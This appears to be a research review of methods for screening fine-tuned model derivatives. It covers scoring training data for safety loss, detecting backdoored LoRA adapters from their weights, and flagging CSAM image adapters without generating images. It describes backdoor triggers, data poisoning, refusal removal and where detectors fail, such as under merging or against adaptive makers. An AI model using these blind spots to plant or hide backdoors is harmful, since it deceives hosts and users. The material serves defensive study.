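If a model's page names its training data, a reviewer can examine the data directly. Searching for offensive content would catch the most obvious cases, but harmless-looking examples can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Two methods from 2026 try to measure how much each example would reduce a model's safety.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* presents a method called SQSD. The researchers train one copy of a model towards safer answers and another on unsafe ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a "safety direction" and a "danger direction", the changes in weights that make the model safer or less safe. When the researchers trained three models on harmless data, the weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, most of the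 drift happened early in training but most of the loss of safety happened later, as if the model could drift a certain amount before becoming much less safe.

SQSD measures how far one example z pushes the weights each way:

SQSD(z) = Σₘ ⟨ΔWₘ(z)/‖ΔWₘ(z)‖, D̂ₘ − Ŝₘ⟩.

Here ΔWₘ(z) is the change that one training step on z would make to the m-th weight matrix. D̂ₘ and Ŝₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is larger when two changes point the same way. A high score means the example pushes the model more towards danger than safety. Dividing by the length of ΔWₘ(z) keeps short answers from scoring too high, and the method works badly without this division.

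To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, the two general instruction sets that Qi and colleagues also used. They then fine-tuned five fresh copies of the model, each on 1,000 examples from a different level of the ranking. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, with one of two versions of the danger direction, the rate of harmful answers was 71.3% after training on the riskiest examples and 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% at successively lower levels. The rate fell with each lower level in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

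Hindsight may explain some of that success. SQSD computes its gradients at a partly trained version of the model, and the researchers mostly chose the version whose safety was most sensitive to drift. In three of the 12 combinations, they switched to another version because the scores didn't consistently predict the loss of safety. A reviewer scoring a new dataset wouldn't have those results to guide the choice.

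A much simpler method, which ranks examples using an existing model that rates how safe text is, came close to SQSD at separating the riskiest data from the safest. On average, training on the riskiest thousand examples by this ranking produced a harmful-answer rate 43.8 percentage points higher than training on the safest thousand, compared with 49.9 points for SQSD. The simpler method was much worse at ordering the levels in between, and got the full sequence right in only one of six cases. Triage mainly aims to find the worst data, so this method may be good enough for a first pass.

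SQSD scores also carried over between models. When the researchers ranked Dolly or Alpaca examples with Llama-3.1-8B and trained Qwen3-8B on them, the harmful-answer rate fell at every step, from 42.6% to 1.6%. When they ranked with Qwen3-8B and trained Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 79.6% to 28.0%. Scores from Qwen3-8B also predicted the order for the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.

### Scores that several models agree on

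The second method is designed mainly to transfer between models. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) scores examples with three models from different companies and averages the results, without using the model that will be fine-tuned.

They start with 100 harmful instructions, each paired with one safe and one unsafe answer. Each scoring model reads these texts, and the researchers record its hidden states, the internal numbers that it computes along the way, from the three layers that most affect refusals. They then find the 16 main directions among the hidden states for safe answers, and another 16 for unsafe answers. If the columns of U are one such set of directions and h is the hidden state for a new example,

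φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

is the share of h's squared length that lies along those directions, from 0 to 1. The example's risk is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over the three models.

Wu and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest risk scores from Alpaca and Dolly and trained four other models on the rest. Averaged over both datasets and two sets of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was 48.0% without filtering, 42.4% after removing a random 20%, and 15.1% after removing the riskiest 20%. The best competing filter lowered it to 23.7%. General usefulness hardly changed, so most of the safety loss seems to come from a small part of the data that isn't needed for ordinary tasks.

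Wu and colleagues also score passages within an answer. A model's hidden state at each token (a word or part of a word) reflects everything before it, so one dangerous sentence can make the harmless text after it look risky too. They therefore score each passage by its largest increase in risk from one token to the next. They use this score to exclude risky passages from training, but it could also help a reviewer choose which few sentences of a long dataset to read.

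Scoring about 14,000 Dolly examples took 64 minutes, and a host could reuse the result for every model trained on the same data. There are 719 distinct datasets named for the uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' collection. If each were as large as Dolly, scoring all of them would take about a month on the same hardware.

### From examples to whole models

Both methods rank examples within a dataset, but a host needs to rank models. The results in both papers show why it would be inadequate to score each derivative by the average score of its training data, or by the share of its examples above some threshold. Neither paper tests these approaches on public derivatives.

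Wu and colleagues trained Phi-3-medium and Gemma-3-12B on the same unfiltered Alpaca data. Phi-3-medium then gave harmful answers to 76.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and Gemma-3-12B to 31.1%. A risk score based only on the training data would be the same for both. The gap was even wider between the two coding models that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned from different base models.

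A usable score would have to combine the risk in the data with the fragility of the base model. A host could estimate fragility by fine-tuning each popular base model on a few datasets with known scores and measuring how much safety it loses. This is practical for a few dozen base models, and the results would apply to thousands of derivatives. Differences in training settings would still add error, and publishers may not report those settings.

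The scores may also miss some kinds of harm. Both papers fine-tune on two general-purpose datasets and test with general harmful requests. Wu and colleagues leave multilingual data and medical, legal and financial uses to future work. A dataset of loan decisions that teaches a model to discriminate could easily score low. So could a dataset that plants a backdoor, since its examples may look harmless apart from the trigger.

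### When the publisher does not name the data

All of this depends on knowing the training data, and reviewers usually don't know it. Only 637 (5.5%) of the 11,598 models that UFinder labelled uncensored list their datasets. Most of the others are compressed copies, which have no training data of their own, but 637 is still only 39% of the 1,620 models that someone trained or fine-tuned. A host also can't confirm a list from the model's page, because a publisher can name a harmless dataset and leave out the few harmful examples that undid the model's refusals.

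Treating a model as suspicious just because data is missing would help little, because it would also penalise too many harmless models. The same is true of missing risk sections.

How well a reviewer can predict risk depends on the kind of derivative. The parent's identity is good evidence of a compressed copy's risk, and the parents of a merge give a reasonable estimate. If the publisher advertises a model's lack of refusals, the reviewer does not need to predict it, but may need to test how capable the model is. Prediction is hardest for an ordinary-looking fine-tune with undisclosed training data. The reviewer can learn from its page which base model it uses, and perhaps from that how easily the refusals can be removed, but not whether this training run removed them. However, the publisher has uploaded the changed weights, so the reviewer can examine those.

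## Detecting risk from changed weights in language models

A derivative's weights record what its maker changed, whether or not the model page mentions it. If W is one of the base model's weight matrices and W′ is the same matrix in the derivative, the weight difference is

ΔW = W′ − W.

A LoRA adapter's file already contains the weight change ΔW, as the product (α/r)BA. For other derivatives, a host has to subtract the base model's weights from the derivative's. The host can get ΔW either way without running the model or knowing its training data. But ΔW can have millions of entries for each matrix, so a reviewer needs a way to summarise them.

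### Singular values and directions

Each matrix takes in a list of numbers a, part of the model's internal state, and outputs Wa. Fine-tuning therefore changes the output by ΔW·a. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits ΔW into separate parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a unit vector in the input space, and each u is a unit vector in the output space. The first part multiplies the input's component along v₁ by the singular value σ₁ and adds the result to the output along u₁. The parts are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest.

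If ΔW has rows (0.528, 0.296) and (0.604, 0.528), its singular values are 1 and 0.1. The input (0.8, 0.6) lies along v₁ and changes the output by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The input (0.6, −0.8) is just as long but lies along v₂ and changes the output by (0.08, −0.06), which has length 0.1. ΔW therefore mostly affects inputs that resemble (0.8, 0.6), which is hard to see from its four entries.

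### Why the size of the change is a poor score

The simplest score is the total size of the change, usually measured by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is about 1.005 in the example. A matrix with 0.71 in both diagonal positions and zeros elsewhere has almost the same norm, even though it affects inputs in every direction equally and the example doesn't.

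The size of a weight change depends heavily on training length and learning rate, and neither is a good guide to harm. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples damaged its safety far more than a full pass through the Alpaca dataset, which is much larger and probably changed the weights more.

Compression changes nearly every weight without teaching the model anything. Suppose rounding adds an independent error of typical size ε to each entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The Frobenius norm of the errors, which measures their total size, is about 4,096ε. Because the errors are spread over thousands of directions, their largest singular value is only about 128ε. An edit in a single direction could have the same largest singular value with a Frobenius norm only about 3% as large. Adding such an edit to the rounding errors would barely change their Frobenius norm,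 but it might still be detectable from the singular values.

### Spectral signs of a backdoor

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use singular values to look for backdoored adapters. A backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so they expected it to concentrate ΔW in a few directions. They compute five statistics:

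- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the concentration, which is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values;
- the entropy, −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is each singular value's share of that sum;
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest.

The example matrix has a concentration of 0.91 and an entropy of 0.30, compared with 0.5 and 0.69 for the evenly spread matrix of the same size.

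The detector takes these statistics from four matrices in one layer's attention block, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into one score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three base models, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters each time. They tested each detector on another 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters, and it classified all 100 correctly.

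They also measured how well each statistic alone works on the adapters used to build the detectors. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the four matrices.

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
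| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

The two measures of size rank last for every model. Models differ in which statistic works best, and can also differ in whether a high or a low value is the warning sign. A host therefore couldn't use one detector for every base model.

The perfect test results show that the detector recognises new adapters made with familiar recipes, but not that it would work on the many adapters on a hub that were made differently. The harmless test adapters used four of the eight datasets that the researchers had already used to build the detector. The backdoored ones had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates, from 1% to 5% of the training examples, as those used to build it. Only the random seeds were new. The adapters also appear to change just one layer, whereas adapters on a hub commonly change matrices throughout the model.

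Even for familiar recipes, testing a detector on 50 harmless adapters without a false alarm shows only that its false positive rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the adapters flagged by a detector with a 6% false positive rate would have one.

In Llama, the researchers could sometimes read the planted response from the weights by translating the strongest direction in one matrix into its 20 closest words or word fragments. With 5% poisoning, the planted response ranked about fifth on this list on average. With 1% poisoning, it was usually missing from the list, although the detector still flagged those adapters.

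### When the same score fails on another model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a weight-based score for detecting backdoored adapters on two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The score measures how much the size of the weight change varies across an adapter's matrices, after adjusting for their dimensions. It perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters among 34 made from the 1.5B model. On the 7B model, its AUROC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the larger model's weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The 7B comparison included only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough estimate, though it is well below 1.

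The cutoff also failed when the adapter's rank changed. A cutoff set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A host can easily fix this by setting a separate cutoff for each rank, since the adapter's configuration file lists its rank.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the score's AUROC was 0.56. The average size of the weight change ranked the adapters perfectly, but Lelle had only six. A useless statistic would rank six adapters perfectly by chance at least one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics. A short behavioural test kept its original cutoff on both new models.

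To use either weight-based method, a host would need known examples for each popular base model. It could make these itself, perhaps 500 adapters per base model, but they would cover only the kinds of backdoor its staff thought to plant.

### Predicting what an adapter does

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, train a neural network to predict facts about an adapter from its weights. Different files can contain the same change. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA the same, but a network that reads B and A directly gets different inputs. W2T instead gives the network the singular values and directions of BA, which don't depend on how the file divides the change between the two matrices. Without this step, W2T did only slightly better than networks that read the raw files.

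The decomposition is fast because an adapter of rank r has at most r non-zero singular values. Han and colleagues reduce the problem to decomposing an r-by-r matrix, which takes about 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the full ΔW. Processing a million adapters with 56 changed matrices each would take about 12 hours, not counting the time to download and open the files.

In the most successful language test, the network predicted how accurately an adapter would answer school science questions. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 adapters of Llama-3.2-3B on the same questions with different settings. On adapters the network had not seen, its predictions were off by an average of 0.32 percentage points. However, because every adapter had the same training data, the network may only have needed to detect how strongly each was trained.

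Predicting the content of the training data was much harder. For 20,000 adapters, each trained on one short text, the network predicted which emotions the text expressed with an AUROC of 0.61. One text leaves little trace in the weights, so this result doesn't rule out detecting an adapter trained on thousands of harmful examples.

Similarity search may be more useful for triage. Han and colleagues used the network trained on science questions to find adapters with the same purpose in a mixed pool of 1,296. It scored 65.7 on a standard ranking measure where 100 is perfect, compared with 35.7 for a direct comparison of the raw weights. It did worse than the direct comparison on mathematics adapters, scoring 25.0 against 33.4. A host that had confirmed one harmful adapter could use such a search to find similar ones, even if their pages had nothing in common.

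Han and colleagues don't try to predict refusal rates, but a host could do so by training the same kind of network on adapters whose rates it had measured. This would address a more common problem than backdoors.

### Watching the directions while the model runs

Summary statistics describe the shape of a weight change but not its subject matter. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) try to infer the subject matter from the directions of the change. Their method, Weight Watch, compares each fine-tune with its base model and takes the 20 strongest output directions from two matrices in every layer, chosen because their outputs feed directly into the model's running internal state. Finding the directions requires only the weights, but every later step requires running the model.

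To calibrate the method, Zhong and Raghunathan run the fine-tune on about 50,000 ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest similarity between each direction and the model's internal state at any token. Weight Watch then flags any input that falls outside one of these ranges. They also derive an upper limit on the false positive rate. For each direction, the nth ordinary input has a 1/n chance of being the lowest so far and a 1/n chance of being the highest. With t directions, the limit is therefore about 2t/n, and doubling the number of calibration inputs halves it.

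Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor set-ups, most of them on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. In eight, Weight Watch flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered prompts by the time the model had finished answering, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 66.7%, although they claim at least 93% for all nine in the paper's summary. They attribute the lower rate to triggers such as "2024", which also appear in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the experiment with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

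In the models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained themselves, Weight Watch was already flagging most triggered prompts at training step 100, although the backdoors did not take hold until about step 250. The directions therefore reflect what a model was trained on, which may not yet affect its behaviour.

They chose weights over activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) because activation methods usually need examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one backdoored model, a standard analysis of activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but failed when it contained ten. A single direction from the weights separated them cleanly.

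Weight Watch also outperformed both alternatives on five backdoored models, flagging at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each. BEAT, an existing method that looks only at the model's answers, flagged between 0.3% and 32%, with a false positive rate of 2%. Measuring the size of the difference between the two models' activations gave inconsistent results. It flagged 97% of triggered prompts in one model and 12% in another, as well as between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger.

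These rates are all for individual inputs, but a host has to rank models. Someone running a backdoored model could use Weight Watch to block the trigger when it arrives. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately include it in a test, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they can't find a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the texts they use.

### Auditing a model through its directions

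The same directions can help a reviewer identify what a fine-tune focused on. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme similarity to it, and GPT-5.1 summarised what a sample of them had in common.

The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, one in OLMo and two in Llama. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user but did not reveal the gap between OLMo and Llama.

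It can also miss whole subjects. Politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's training examples, depending on the dataset, but no summary mentioned it. A subject's absence from the summaries is therefore poor evidence that it was absent from the training data.

Audits work better when the training was narrow. One test model had been trained to forget Harry Potter, and 1.8% of its extreme conversations mentioned him by name, compared with 0.1% or less for five other models. If a derivative's directions pointed to malware in the same way, a reviewer would know which specialist tests to run. But the audit uses a million conversations per model, which is far too many for a queue of thousands of models, so it belongs in a full review.

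### Traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, get similar information from much less text. They run the base model and the fine-tune on 10,000 random web passages and subtract one model's activations from the other's. They use only the first five tokens of each passage, about 50,000 tokens in total, and average the differences at each position. Random text works because narrow training shifts the model's activations even on text unrelated to the training subject.

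Researchers interpret the shift that fine-tuning causes in a model's internal state in two ways. They find the words the shift most resembles, and they add an amplified copy of it to the model's state to see what the model writes. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the closest words included "stocks" and "investments". When asked for a joke with the amplified shift added, the model wrote a sales pitch for high-growth shares.

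Minder and colleagues studied 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on false facts, bad advice, a word game or, in one case, number sequences that gave the model a hidden preference for cats. GPT-5 then tried to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. With the traces, it was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose, and over 30 times better at identifying the details, as when it could only question the models.

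These fine-tunes are unusually easy to analyse because all of a model's training examples share a theme. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a kind of overfitting, and when they mixed ordinary text into the training data, the traces mostly disappeared. In some cases the mixing also weakened the training's intended effect. Many public fine-tunes are trained on mixed data, and a few hundred harmful examples among thousands of ordinary ones might leave little trace. A clear trace can justify reviewing a derivative sooner, but reviewers shouldn't lower its priority because they find none.

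### From laboratory adapters to a hub

A host has to rely on the publisher to declare which base model was used, whereas researchers who train their own test models already know. Zhong and Raghunathan tested Weight Watch without subtracting the base model's weights, on five backdoored models where it had been nearly perfect with subtraction. It still detected every triggered prompt in two of them. In the other three it detected only 7%, 43% and 45% of triggered prompts, even with a false positive rate of about 10%.

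Naming a close relative of the true parent as the base can also mislead the analysis. If a publisher fine-tunes a company's chat model but lists the company's original pretrained model as the base, ΔW will include all of the company's chat training. The strongest directions may then reflect the company's training rather than the publisher's. To find the true parent, a host can subtract several candidate base models in turn and compare the size of the differences. The true parent should normally leave the smallest one. This would also help to place derivatives with no declared base, such as the 777 repositories that 10a Labs could not trace.

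Merging models weakens the signal. Averaging two fine-tunes of the same base model gives a weight change of ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂. Where the two changes use different directions, every singular value drops by half, and a direction that stood out in one parent may rank below the other parent's directions. Han and colleagues leave merged adapters to future work. When a merged model's page names its parents, a host would do better to screen the parents. For a compressed copy, a host would do better to screen the uncompressed original, which gives the same information without the rounding error.

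The larger gap is that the detectors from Lelle and from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues only detect backdoors, and nobody knows how common these are on hubs. Fine-tuning has been shown to remove a model's refusals by accident, but neither detector has been trained to recognise models changed in this way. The danger direction from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* might help, since a host could measure how far a derivative's whole weight change (ΔW) points along it. The host would first have to compute the direction for each base model and check the scores against measured refusal rates.

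None of these studies shows that its method works against makers who know about it and try to avoid detection, so reviewers can't assume a derivative from an untrusted source is safe because it has a low score.

Detecting risk from changed weights looks more promising for image adapters. W2T predicted the attributes of faces in an image adapter's training data with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for emotions in text. Reviewers of image adapters may also have legal reasons not to run the model at all.

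## Screening image adapters without generating images

A reviewer can normally find out what an image adapter does by loading it, entering prompts and looking at the pictures. When the suspected content is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), that test may itself be a crime. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the United States and several other jurisdictions it is unlawful to attempt to generate CSAM, whatever the motive and even if the attempt fails. Hosts still can't ignore these adapters, because they are small files that offenders can easily exchange, and offenders train some of them to depict a particular child.

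### The law on testing

UK law already prohibits making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM, but according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it did not previously cover the fine-tuned models that produce this material. The Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The wording includes electronic information, so it should cover an adapter file. In late August 2026, the Act's official text still gave no start date for the offence.

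Under the new law, a host that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Anyone charged with possession or supply also has a defence if they had no cause to suspect the file. A high risk score might count as cause to suspect, so a host that screens adapters may not be able to leave flagged ones in an ordinary review queue. A further defence, for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, could protect a host that keeps a suspicious adapter for examination. That defence applies only to the new offence, so generating images from the adapter would still have to be lawful under the older laws.

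Reviewers can't avoid the problem by testing only for lawful adult content. *Unabsichtlich KI-generierte Kinder- und Jugendpornografie* (2026), a statement from the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, describes an experiment that generated 400,000 erotic images with six widely used image generators, using prompts that all asked for adults. Automated age estimation classed some of the people as minors for every generator, and in up to 36% of images for the worst one. Age estimators make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain, but a tester who saves an image of this kind may still be committing an offence. If widely used generators can produce these images by accident, asking whether someone trained an adapter to produce them is also more useful than asking whether it can.

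Testing adult content has since become riskier in the UK. Possessing pornographic images in which someone pretends to be under 16, including realistic AI images, has been an offence since 6 November 2026, according to law firm PCB Byrne's note *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). People with a legitimate reason for having an image have a defence.

The UK government can now make regulations that permit chosen organisations to hold illegal image generators for testing. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the original plan to let technology companies and child safety charities test models before release. In the United States, Tech Policy Press's *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* covers a Stanford proposal to protect companies from prosecution when they test their own models. OpenAI's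 *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that US states protect good-faith prevention work.

Even with such exceptions, a few authorised testers could examine only a small number of adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained on Civitai in a single month. A host needs a way to decide which adapters to refer to the testers without generating any images itself.

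### Gaussian probing

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and the child safety organisation Thorn developed a method called Gaussian probing for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several steps, normally guided by a prompt. It works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder then turns into an image. Gaussian probing runs the steps without a prompt and never uses the decoder.

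The auditor loads the adapter, draws m samples of random noise ν₁, …, νₘ from a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and runs each through T steps. At every step t, the auditor records the activations H⁽ᵗ⁾ at a chosen layer. The average of all these activations describes the adapter:

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ),

where Δ is the adapter's weight change. A linear classifier, trained on adapters with known labels, then uses Φ(Δ) to predict whether someone trained this one on harmful content.

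An approximation shows why this might work better than comparing weights directly. If Δ is small,

H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) − H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ vec(Δ).

Here vec(Δ) is the weight change written as one long list, and Jₜ records how sensitive each activation is to each weight. Weight changes that hardly affect the model's computation therefore have little influence on Φ. A classifier applied directly to the weights is not given this information about which changes matter.

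Other methods for analysing weights optimise the inputs to separate the two classes. Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided this because the optimised inputs might make a model generate CSAM, and searching for them could count as intent to generate it. An earlier method for auditing image adapters without generating anything needs sample images of the suspected content, so it can't be used here.

The researchers first tested Gaussian probing on adult pornography, which is legal to use. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on pornography, using three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. They chose each adapter's training settings at random so that a classifier could not succeed by learning that one class used longer training or higher ranks. Gaussian probing and a simpler classifier, which used random combinations of the raw weight changes, both separated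 the classes almost perfectly under ordinary cross-validation.

In a harder test, the researchers left one ordinary dataset and one pornographic dataset out of training, then tested the classifiers on adapters made from those two. Both methods still did well. Gaussian probing worked better on SDXL, but using the raw weights worked better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.

### Dataset shortcuts

Suriyakumar and colleagues still prefer Gaussian probing, because they think the classifier using raw weights scored higher by detecting which dataset an adapter was trained on. Collections of photographs can differ in style, resolution or subject mix, and training can leave traces of those differences in the weights. A classifier that learns these traces might fail on harmful adapters trained on a different collection.

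To check, they trained classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. Classifiers using raw weights could often distinguish two ordinary datasets or two pornographic ones. Those using Gaussian probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX did little better than guessing on such pairs, but could still separate ordinary datasets from pornographic ones. On SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to reflect both the content and the specific dataset.

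This doesn't fully explain why raw weights did better in the harder test. The classifier had never seen adapters from the two held-out datasets, so it could not have recognised them. It might have used some irrelevant feature that the pornographic datasets shared, but the pairwise comparisons don't show this, because raw weights can contain information about the dataset without a classifier relying on it.

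An experiment with public adapters gives stronger evidence that the classifiers use a shortcut. The researchers collected roughly 500 ordinary and 500 adult SDXL adapters from Civitai. Gaussian probing distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.924, and a classifier using the raw weights reached 0.920. But the groups also differed in their training settings. The adult adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the ordinary ones, and twice the median learning rate. A classifier that used only the size of the weight change in each layer did about as well as the one using raw weights.

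When the researchers rescaled the test adapters so that every layer's change had the same size, the raw-weight classifier's AUROC fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.943. Multiplying a weight change by a constant normally makes its effect stronger or weaker, so the researchers' assumption that rescaling leaves each adapter's function unchanged is doubtful. The result still shows that the raw-weight classifier depended heavily on the size of the weight changes, which an uploader can alter.

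### Results on harmful adapters

The main test compared adapters specialised for CSAM, which authorised organisations already held, with about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai. The researchers did not possess the CSAM adapters or any of the underlying images. The last column below applies the earlier calculation for a test without failures to the number of harmful adapters.

| Base model | Noise samples per adapter | Harmful adapters detected | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
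|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 18 of 18 | under 1% | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 512 | 34 of 34 | under 1% | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4 | 74 of 74 | 4.21% | 4% |

The classifiers also flagged about 2% to 4% of adult adapters, depending on the base model. Some of these may be specialised for CSAM, since nobody had verified how the Civitai adapters were trained. The researchers recommend inspecting them further, but nobody can settle the question by generating images.

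tportal's *Novi test razotkriva opasne AI modele bez stvaranja ilegalnog sadržaja*, a Croatian news story based on an MIT article, gives the result as 100% accuracy. The 100% is the detection rate. Accuracy would also count the harmless adapters that the method flagged.

A more serious doubt is that the harmful and harmless adapters came from different places. The harmful ones might share a few makers, a training program or a modified base model, and the classifier could have learned to recognise those. The rescaling test rules out only one version of this dataset shortcut. If one person made several of the 18 adapters, their work could also have been in both the training and test sets, and the miss rate could be higher than the figure in the table. Outsiders can't check because Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold the adapters' origins, so that nobody can use the paper to find them. They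 describe the result as evidence that the groups are separable in these data, and don't claim near-perfect detection in practice.

### Reading the strongest direction

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute train a classifier only on harmless adapters and don't run the model. For each weight matrix that an adapter changes, they take the leading left singular vector of the change, u₁, which is the output direction the change affects most.

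To explain why u₁ should reveal an adapter's subject, they use a simplified adapter whose change to one matrix is

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so that ΔW·x = γ(aᵀx)w.

The vector a determines which inputs x activate the change, w is what the change adds to the output, and γ sets its strength. For this adapter, u₁ points along w whatever the value of γ, so rescaling the adapter doesn't change u₁. Changing the trigger word shouldn't change u₁ either. A real adapter changes the output in more than one direction, but u₁ stays close to w if the change along w is much stronger than the rest.

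For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Africa and colleagues take the u₁ vectors from 16 matrices in the cross-attention blocks, which bring information from the prompt into the image. They join these vectors into a list of 12,480 numbers and give it to a simple classifier.

The researchers trained 957 harmless adapters for this base model, each on one of seven subjects: human faces of different ages (300), groups of related species (300), birds (100), scenes (100), objects (100), textures (47) and land cover (10). The classifier identified the subjects with an average AUROC of 0.976. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to the 0.50 expected by chance.

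In a separate test on adapters trained on faces, the classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces were synthetic and came from one dataset, so the classifier could not have relied on differences between datasets. It also could not recover the training recipe from u₁, with AUROCs of 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. This is reassuring because recipes differed considerably between ordinary and adult adapters on Civitai.

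The seven-subject result is less secure because most subjects each came from a separate dataset. Birds appeared in two datasets, so Africa and colleagues trained a classifier on birds from one and tested it on birds from the other. Its AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on the direction, compared with 0.957 when it had been trained on both. The classifier had clearly learned something about birds, even though it did worse on an unfamiliar source. Some of the drop may be due to differences in the birds, because one dataset covers many species and the other contributed only a group of woodpeckers. There is no comparable test of whether the age classifier works on faces from another source.

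### What public adapters look like

Africa and colleagues also surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large host. Only 21% had detailed training records, including the settings, information about the image dataset, and how often each caption or trigger word appeared. These adapters were all made with one training program. Another program, used for 45%, recorded little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. Whether an adapter has a useful record therefore depends mostly on the software its maker used, and makers can alter the records.

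In the survey, 68.7% of the adapters were based on FLUX models and only 4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Africa and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their screening method might have gaps. They did repeat the main tests on a FLUX model, where the AUROC was 1.000 for the seven subjects and 0.978 for age, but the age test used 150 adapters, half as many as for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

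About a fifth of the adapters changed no attention matrices, so a screen that uses only those matrices could not assess them. In a small test with 120 adapters, u₁ worked just as well on the other matrices. A host could therefore build a second classifier for these adapters.

The text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts, may be a bigger gap. Africa and colleagues did not test u₁ on it, but 49.5% of the adapters with detailed records included changes to it, usually or perhaps always along with changes to other parts. In the controlled study of Gaussian probing, adding text-encoder activations raised the detection rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 28 percentage points, because some adapters changed only the text encoder. Such adapters were probably more common in that study than on a real host, because the researchers chose at random whether to change the text encoder, the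 image part or both.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Gaussian probing | Leading singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Needed, but without decoding an image | Not needed |
| Work per adapter | 15,360 passes through the model for 512 noise samples | A small calculation for each matrix, without a graphics processor |
| Labelled adapters needed for training | Harmless and harmful | Harmless only |
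| Harmful adapters used in tests | 126 | None |

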